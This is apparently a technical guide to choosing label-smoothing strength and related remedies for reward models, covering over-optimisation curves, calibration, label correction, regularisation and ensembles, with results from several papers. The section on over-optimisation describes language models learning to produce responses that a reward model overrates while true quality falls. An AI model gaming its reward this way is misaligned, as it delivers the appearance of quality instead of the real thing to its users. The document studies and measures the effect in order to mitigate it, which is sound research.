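The Ties category of RewardBench 2 is another check that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the rewards. It contains 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Since smoothing shrinks large gaps most, the Ties score could fall at high ε even if accuracy holds steady. However, 102 prompts are enough to detect only a large change.

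### When the reward rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation means the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. A language model trained for high scores will eventually produce responses that the reward model overrates. Label smoothing might reduce the harm by limiting the margin between scores, and therefore how much the reward model can overrate a response, but a smoothed model can still rank a bad response first.

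The amount of preference data affects how soon the decline starts. Aouad and colleagues derive a scaling law where the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference pairs and K is the KL distance from the starting model. Moving further than about log M brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore extends the useful distance by at most about 2.3. For best-of-N sampling, the distance is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so an increase of 2.3 corresponds to sampling about ten times as many responses.

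Yang and colleagues measured the decline with a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained reward models with two billion and seven billion parameters on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. In best-of-N sampling, the gold scores of responses chosen by some ordinary reward models levelled off or fell beyond a KL distance of 4, or about 150 responses, while those reward models' own scores kept rising. With PPO, the decline began early in training. Flipping 25% of the training labels made the decline worse for most methods. In the GRAM experiments, the responses chosen by ordinary reward models began to get worse at a KL distance of about 3, or roughly 54 responses.

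A developer can run the same test on each candidate ε:

1. Save the language model at regular intervals during reinforcement learning, or increase N step by step in best-of-N sampling.
2. Generate responses to the same held-out prompts at each point.
3. Score them with the reward model and with a stronger judge, such as a much larger reward model.
4. Plot both scores against the KL distance.

The judge should not be trained on the reward model's preference pairs, or it may make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained their judge on AlpacaFarm, a different source from their reward models' training data. People should also compare a sample of the responses, because a judge can make other errors, such as favoring longer responses.

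The whole curve matters more than any single point. If quality with ε = 0.01 peaks at a distance of 3 and then drops, while quality with ε = 0.1 rises more slowly but is still improving at 6, a short run would favour 0.01 and a long one 0.1. The best stopping point is the peak of the judge's score, since the reward model's score may peak long after quality has started to fall.

### GRAM's results after reinforcement learning

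The GRAM paper contains a rare comparison of language models trained with smoothed and unsmoothed reward models. Wang and colleagues used PPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with several of their reward models, then had GPT-4 compare its responses with a baseline system's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses. All figures are percentages:

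| Reward model | ID accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| Discriminative, regularised | 72.7 | 77.4 | 5.32 | 4.13 |
| Plain generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 6.75 | 5.80 |
| Generative, frozen embeddings | 65.4 | 82.6 | 8.01 | 7.82 |
| Generative, smoothed | 67.9 | 80.7 | 8.82 | 7.94 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 12.63 | 11.12 |

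The smoothed generative model scored only 0.7 points higher than the plain one on RewardBench, but the length-controlled win rate rose by more than a third, from 5.80 to 7.94. The smoothed model also led to a slightly higher win rate than the model with frozen embeddings, even though that model was 1.9 points more accurate on RewardBench. The reward model with the highest ID accuracy produced the smallest improvement. Wang and colleagues standardised the rewards, so score size probably doesn't explain these differences.

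The result is weak evidence for any particular ε. Wang and colleagues tried only ε = 0.1 in this comparison, so we can't tell whether 0.01 would have done better or worse. The smoothed baseline also most likely used the vanilla version of label smoothing, which hardly limits the margin. GRAM used the two-label version, but its extra training stage could account for its lead.

The differences in win rate may also be partly due to chance. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each raw win rate has a standard error of up to one point, and the table gives only one result per reward model. A developer repeating the comparison should train the language model with at least three seeds for each ε.

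Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave similar results, as long as they suited the language model and its prompts. Neither paper supports using a small difference in benchmark accuracy to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning.

### Confidence on ID and OOD pairs

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

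Smoothing can improve calibration on OOD pairs while harming it on ID pairs. Suppose an unsmoothed model is 90% confident on a group of pairs from each test set, and is right on 90% of the ID pairs but only 80% of the OOD pairs. With ε = 0.1, its confidence would in theory fall to 82%. If accuracy stays the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from zero to 8 points on the ID pairs and shrinks from 10 points to 2 on the OOD pairs. Averaging results across the two test sets would hide these changes.

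Calibration also varies among OOD pairs. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that calibration hardly changed with unfamiliar prompts but did change with unfamiliar responses. It was worse than on ID pairs when the responses were moderately unfamiliar and better when they were very unfamiliar. A developer should therefore measure calibration on responses from the language model whose outputs the reward model will score.

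Recent work finds that accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a RewardBench accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7% for an untuned baseline, compared with 90.9% and 5.2% for its best model. Those two models differ by much more than a change in ε. Among the RewardBench 2 models that Thies and colleagues examined, the link between accuracy and calibration was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They leave open whether better calibration leads to better language models, so better calibration is not yet a good reason to choose one ε over another for reinforcement learning.

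Calibration matters more when a developer uses the margin to decide which judgements to trust. On RM-Bench's normal pairs, *WildReward* (2026) reached 87% accuracy by keeping only predictions with a score gap above 0.2, which were half of the total. *CAMEL* (2026) found that larger margins were more reliable on all three training sets and both benchmarks it tested, which supports using one threshold for all of them. But the threshold has to change with ε. A threshold of 3 could keep many pairs at ε = 0.01 but hardly any at ε = 0.1, where a margin of 2.20 minimizes the loss.

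The developer can compare calibration fairly with the method from *WildReward*, which fits the conversion from margin to probability on half of the pairs and measures the calibration error on the other half. Fitting the conversion separately on ID and OOD pairs shows whether one conversion works for both. If the two fits differ greatly, no value of ε is likely to make the raw probabilities accurate on both kinds of pairs.

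Wrong labels alone can produce such a difference. In the earlier example, a model that picked the better response on 90% of pairs matched only 70% of the ID labels, because a random quarter of them were wrong. A confidence of 70% would be calibrated on these pairs but 20 points too low on equally hard pairs with correct labels. Before blaming unfamiliar data for poor OOD calibration, the developer should carefully relabel a sample of the ID pairs.

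### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A developer may want to recognise unfamiliar inputs as well as score them accurately, for example to send strange responses to a person instead of trusting the reward model's score. These are different abilities, and for image classifiers, smoothing makes unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise.

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on three image collections with different amounts of smoothing, then tested how well the classifiers' outputs separated familiar images from those of other collections. Detection got worse at every smoothing strength, and more so at higher ones, even where smoothing improved accuracy and calibration. They suggest that smoothing trains a network to be less certain about familiar images, which makes them harder to separate from unfamiliar ones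 because detectors use uncertainty to tell the two apart.

No comparable test exists for smoothed reward models. A small margin is also ambiguous, since it may mean that two familiar responses are equally good. A developer who relies on margins to detect OOD pairs can measure the effect of smoothing by repeatedly drawing one ID pair and one OOD pair at random and counting how often the ID pair has the larger absolute margin. A result near 50% means that margins don't help distinguish ID pairs from OOD pairs. If the result moves towards 50% as ε rises, smoothing is weakening the signal, and the developer needs a separate detector or a smaller ε. The 2023 baseline study suggests that a separate detector would work better for unfamiliar responses than for unfamiliar prompts.

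## When no single value will do

A constant ε gives clear preferences and near-ties the same target. At ε = 0.1, the refusal to give out a singer's home address and the question about what kind of running interests the user both get a target of 0.9, although nearly all annotators would agree with the first label and perhaps half with the second. If no compromise between the best ε for ID accuracy and the best ε for OOD accuracy is good enough, a developer can vary ε from pair to pair or correct the labels. Other methods leave the labels unchanged and regularise the model differently, and some have raised both ID and OOD accuracy.

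### Smoothing by the model's own error rate

In theory, the best ε for a pair depends on the share of people who would agree with the recorded choice. That share is unknown when only one person has labelled the pair. Huang and colleagues get around this with confidence-aware label smoothing, which pools all the pairs on which the model is about equally confident:

1. Divide the range of confidence from 50% to 100% into bins, and give every bin the same starting strength.
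2. For each training pair, find the bin that contains the model's current confidence and use that bin's strength in the smoothed loss.
3. Count how many of the predictions made so far in each bin contradict the recorded preference.
4. Set the bin's strength to that share, averaged with the starting value.

If N is the weight of the starting value ε₀, the last step is

ε = (N × ε₀ + contradicted predictions) / (N + all predictions)

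Suppose ε₀ is 0.1 and N is 1,000. If the model has made 10,000 predictions with 80% to 85% confidence and 2,700 of them don't match the labels, the strength for that bin becomes 0.25. If only 300 of 10,000 predictions in the top bin don't match, its strength falls to 0.04. This adds almost no computation, because ordinary training already computes the predictions.

With unlimited data, the algorithm changes a true share p above one half to ½ + 2(p − ½)²:

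| True share | Fitted with constant ε = 0.1 | Fitted with confidence-aware smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 75% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

Near-ties shrink more than under constant smoothing, and clear preferences shrink less. The order of the shares stays the same, so again smoothing can only improve accuracy when data or training is limited.

Setting the smoothing strength by how often the model's confident predictions contradict the labels is reliable only while the training pairs are new to the model. In a second epoch, the model may have memorised some labels, and its confident predictions would then rarely contradict them. The strength would drop just when more smoothing is needed to counter memorisation. Counting contradictions on held-out pairs instead would avoid this.

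Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with DPO on language models of 7 and 15 billion parameters, not on reward models. The resulting models won more comparisons than they lost against models trained by DPO with constant smoothing, whether the judge was GPT-4 or the reward model ArmoRM. The starting strength made little difference. The paper gives starting values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, but these fit its loss only as values of 1 − ε, so the strengths were probably 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Part of the gain could come from a higher average strength, so a fairer baseline would use a constant ε equal to the average the algorithm applied.

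### Letting the model revise its labels

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, also give each pair its own strength, but they take it from the model's prediction for that pair. After every epoch, they replace each label with a weighted average:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability

They set β to 0.7 for their reward models. A recorded preference starts with a label of 1. If the model gives that preference a probability of 95%, the new label is 0.965, equivalent to smoothing with ε = 0.035. A probability of 60% gives a label of 0.72, or ε = 0.28. A probability of 20% gives 0.44, which is below 0.5 and so reverses the preference.

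The method is meant for datasets in which annotators compare some pairs of responses far more often than others. Suppose they compare response A with B 1,000 times but with C only once, and 73% of people would prefer A to C. With the ordinary loss, the gap between the scores for A and C grows without limit, and there is a 27% chance that it grows in the wrong direction. Constant smoothing at ε = 0.1 would stop the gap at 2.20 but would not correct its direction. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the label for the rare comparison moves to one half before the gap grows large, while the scores for the frequent comparison reach the right gap before the labels move far.

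This depends on stopping training in time. Zhu and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons there are, their equations have only one resting point, where the gap is zero and the label is one half. In practice, they returned at the end of each epoch to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, partly because one bad round of labels can damage the model.

They trained reward models with 125 million to three billion parameters on Anthropic's data, using a six-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels. With fixed labels, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, whereas with revised labels it kept falling until it levelled off. When they then trained a small language model with PPO, its true reward declined within a few thousand steps under the reward model trained on fixed labels, but kept growing under the one trained on revised labels.

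A developer who trains for a single epoch gains nothing from the method, because it first revises the labels after that epoch. Zhu and colleagues report loss rather than accuracy, and they report no loss on OOD pairs. Their simulated annotator made only random errors. If real annotators favour longer responses, the model will learn that bias, and the revised labels will reflect it.

### A vote among ten reward models

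Wang, Zheng and colleagues used their ten reward models to find bad labels before the main training run. They trained the models on the same pairs in different orders, then averaged the models' margins on each pair to measure how strongly the scores agreed with the label. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, so the models tended to score the response labeled worse above the one labeled better, even after training on those labels.

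To see what each kind of pair contributes, they sorted the data by average margin, split it into ten equal groups and trained a new model on each. On the validation pairs, models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and those trained on the other six did better than guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two groups made them useful training data, which means most of the original labels in those groups were wrong.

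Smoothing also reduced the harm from the lowest group, but neither the paper's main text nor its appendix states which strengths the researchers tried. The strength matters because smoothing below 0.5 only weakens a wrong label, while smoothing above 0.5 reverses it, which amounts to flipping.

The experiments don't support the recommendation in the paper's introduction to use smoothing for ambiguous pairs. Smoothing had almost no effect in the fourth group, where the two responses were almost equally good. For their full training runs, Wang, Zheng and colleagues smoothed the pairs with negative averages instead.

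They also asked for wider gaps on clearer pairs by using the average margin as m in the shifted loss described earlier, −log σ(Δ − m). If a developer smooths this loss as well, each pair gets its own best margin:

Δ* = m + ln((1 − ε) / ε)

At ε = 0.1, the loss is smallest when the reward gap is 2.70 for a pair with margin m = 0.5 and 5.20 for a pair with m = 3. On the tenth of the data with the widest margins, combining label smoothing with the margin shift worked better than the shift alone, which brought only a small gain. The printed version of the loss subtracts m outside the logarithm, where it has no effect on training, so the brackets are worth checking before copying it.

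In the full training runs, which method looked best depended on the test labels. On the original validation labels, ordinary training and the shifted loss beat the methods that repaired labels, though they peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested on labels from GPT-4 and on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original annotator. On both, the two methods without repairs fluctuated widely, while the methods that repaired labels stayed stable and did better overall.

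The repairs also helped in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, language models trained with unrepaired reward models drifted rapidly and erratically late in training, while those trained with repaired ones drifted at a steady rate. GPT-4 judged the language models trained with repaired reward models clearly better on harmful prompts, but the gain was smaller on ordinary requests for help. Each comparison used only 100 prompts.

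Training ten extra models takes a lot of compute, but a developer who has just run a sweep already has 20 or more. The developer needs to rescale the models' margins before averaging them, because a larger ε produces narrower margins. A more serious problem is that all the models learn the annotators' habits and may all give the wrong answer on a correctly labeled pair, so people should check a sample of the proposed flips before applying them.

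### Correcting for a known error rate

When a known share of labels is flipped at random, the loss can cancel their average effect. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduces the Robust DPO loss, which subtracts a term where label smoothing adds one, and shows that it extends to reward models. Its parameter, written e here, is the share of flipped labels.

Smoothing makes the model less confident than the recorded labels, whereas the corrected loss aims to recover the confidence that clean labels would have supported. With unlimited data and one label in ten flipped at random, the fitted probabilities are:

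| True share | Recorded share | Smoothed, ε = 0.1 | Corrected, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 56% | 60% |
| 75% | 70% | 66% | 75% |
| 95% | 86% | 79% | 95% |
| 100% | 90% | 82% | 100% |

All four columns rank the pairs in the same order, so a model that can fit every pair is equally accurate with either loss. A discriminative model could still benefit from the corrected loss. Random flips distort its margins exactly as smoothing does, and in the earlier example with four responses, that distortion put A above D although D was better. The corrected loss would put D back above A.

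The risk is overestimating the error rate, e. If 90% of the records favour A and the developer sets e to 0.2, the corrected probability is (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 117%. No margin can produce a probability above 100%, so the margin grows without limit.

The correction needs more data even when it uses the right error rate. It adds e / (1 − 2e) to the steepness of the ordinary loss on each pair, whether the label is right or wrong. That is 0.125 at an error rate of 10% and 2 at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of pairs must grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%.

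Their main experiment was a simple one. GPT-2 wrote endings for film reviews, and a sentiment classifier, which scored positive reviews close to 1, stood in for people's true preferences. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. The final language models received these average scores:

| Training labels and loss | Reward model, then PPO | DPO |
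|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The correction came closest to the results with clean labels in both columns. Smoothing did better than the ordinary loss when a reward model was involved but worse with DPO, so DPO results may not hold for reward models.

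Few preference datasets have errors like these. Annotators mostly disagree on near-ties, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, so using their disagreement rate as e would count the same uncertainty twice. The correction is better suited to mechanical errors, such as software that sometimes stores the two responses in the wrong order. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation. But with plenty of data, the ordinary loss on equally noisy held-out labels would be lowest at a rate of zero, so the developer needs a sample of carefully checked labels.

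### Regularisation and averaging

Methods that don't touch the labels have better evidence of raising both accuracies. Yang and colleagues start from the idea that preference training distorts what the language model had already learned. An ordinary reward model replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. They keep both layers and train them together:

total loss = (1 − w) × reward loss + w × text-generation loss

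In the simplest version, the second term rewards the model for assigning high probability to the preferred response. Both layers use the same internal representations, which must therefore stay useful for generating text. The weight w is usually 0.01.

The main alternative in their experiments was an ensemble, which averages the scores of three reward models trained with different seeds. The table shows accuracy for Gemma 2B, in per cent:

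| Method | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback (ID) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| Text-generation term | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
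| Text-generation term | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |

Unlike label smoothing, both methods beat ordinary training on every test at both data sizes. The ID gain of 1.1 points with 400,000 pairs is about three standard errors if the two models rank 10% of the 8,000 test pairs differently. The 6.4-point gain on HHH-Alignment amounts to only about 14 answers, but accuracy also rose on the other OOD sets.

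On RewardBench, smoothing helped this model only in Reasoning. With 400,000 pairs, the text-generation term left Reasoning unchanged but added 2.3 points in Chat and 4.1 each in Chat Hard and Safety.

The regularised models in the table had a two-layer scoring head, while the ordinary models had a single-layer one. This difference may explain part of the gain but not all of it, because a regularised version with a single-layer head also beat ordinary training on RewardBench, by 3.3 points with 400,000 pairs and 5.0 with 40,000. That version needed a smaller regularisation weight, 0.001, so the method adds a parameter to tune. OOD accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues raised the weight to 0.1.

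The text-generation term helped most when data was scarce, raising Mistral 7B's RewardBench average by 10.2 points with 40,000 pairs and by 1.3 with 400,000. In best-of-N sampling, responses chosen by a 7B reward model trained with the term reached a true score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training. Le and colleagues' penalty on drift from the original language model, described earlier, uses the same idea but has had more mixed results.

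An ensemble of three models takes three times as much computing power to train and run as a single model. Yang and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to train one Gemma model on 40,000 pairs. But a sweep with four seeds per value already contains an ensemble for each ε, so a developer can test averaging without training more models. The developer could also average models trained with the two best values of ε, once their margins are on the same scale, though Yang and colleagues didn't try this. Taking the lowest of the three scores instead of the average reduced accuracy, although it sometimes worked better in reinforcement learning.

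### Keeping scores centred

The sum-to-zero penalty of Hong and colleagues costs almost nothing. It adds the square of the average score in each training batch to the ordinary loss:

loss = −log σ(Δ) + λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

Hong and colleagues found that ordinary training widens margins largely by increasing the magnitude of the model's internal representations, and that the increase varies more and more between responses. They argue that this makes the model unreliable on new data, and they use the penalty to limit extreme scores.

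The penalty pushes every score in the batch up or down equally, so unlike smoothing, it doesn't limit margins directly. It can affect accuracy only through the network's shared weights.

Hong and colleagues report that the penalty beat the other methods they tested on all four combinations of familiar and new prompts and responses, which would mean a gain on both ID and OOD pairs. By contrast, the RM-Bench results described earlier were mostly a trade between easy and hard pairs, though that may still be worthwhile. When they used an eight-billion-parameter reward model for reinforcement learning, the penalty cut the length of the language model's responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 40% and raised its win rate by 7%. The penalty requires a separate score for each response, so it doesn't apply to generative reward models like GRAM.

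### Matching the remedy to the sweep

| Finding | Remedy to try | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A larger ε helps on near-ties but hurts on clear pairs | Confidence-aware smoothing | No test of reward-model accuracy |
| Held-out loss rises after the first epoch at every ε | Stopping earlier, or iterative data smoothing | Simulated labels and no OOD accuracy |
| New annotators reverse most labels that the models reject | Flipping those labels | One dataset, and shared habits can mislead the vote |
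| A known share of labels is flipped at random | Corrected loss | A simple task with 40% of labels flipped |
| Models with the same ε but different seeds disagree on many OOD pairs | Averaging their scores | Ensembles of only three models |
| OOD accuracy falls during training while ID accuracy rises | Text-generation term | No models above eight billion parameters |
| Accuracy is poor when the worse response has the more elaborate style | Sum-to-zero penalty | Losses on easy pairs |

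The links between findings and remedies are mostly inferred from how the methods work. None of these experiments diagnosed a disagreement between two values of ε and then showed that the matching remedy removed it. Averaging seeds is the natural first step because the models already exist. Among the methods that need new training, the text-generation term has the best results.

A remedy can raise both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy and still leave them peaking at different values of ε. To check for this, the developer can train models at the two leading values with and without the remedy, using the same seeds, and compare them on the report set. If the remedy makes the models at the two values equally accurate on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution pairs, the choice of ε no longer matters much. If the disagreement remains but the models at both values improve, the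 developer can keep the remedy and apply the same selection rule as before.
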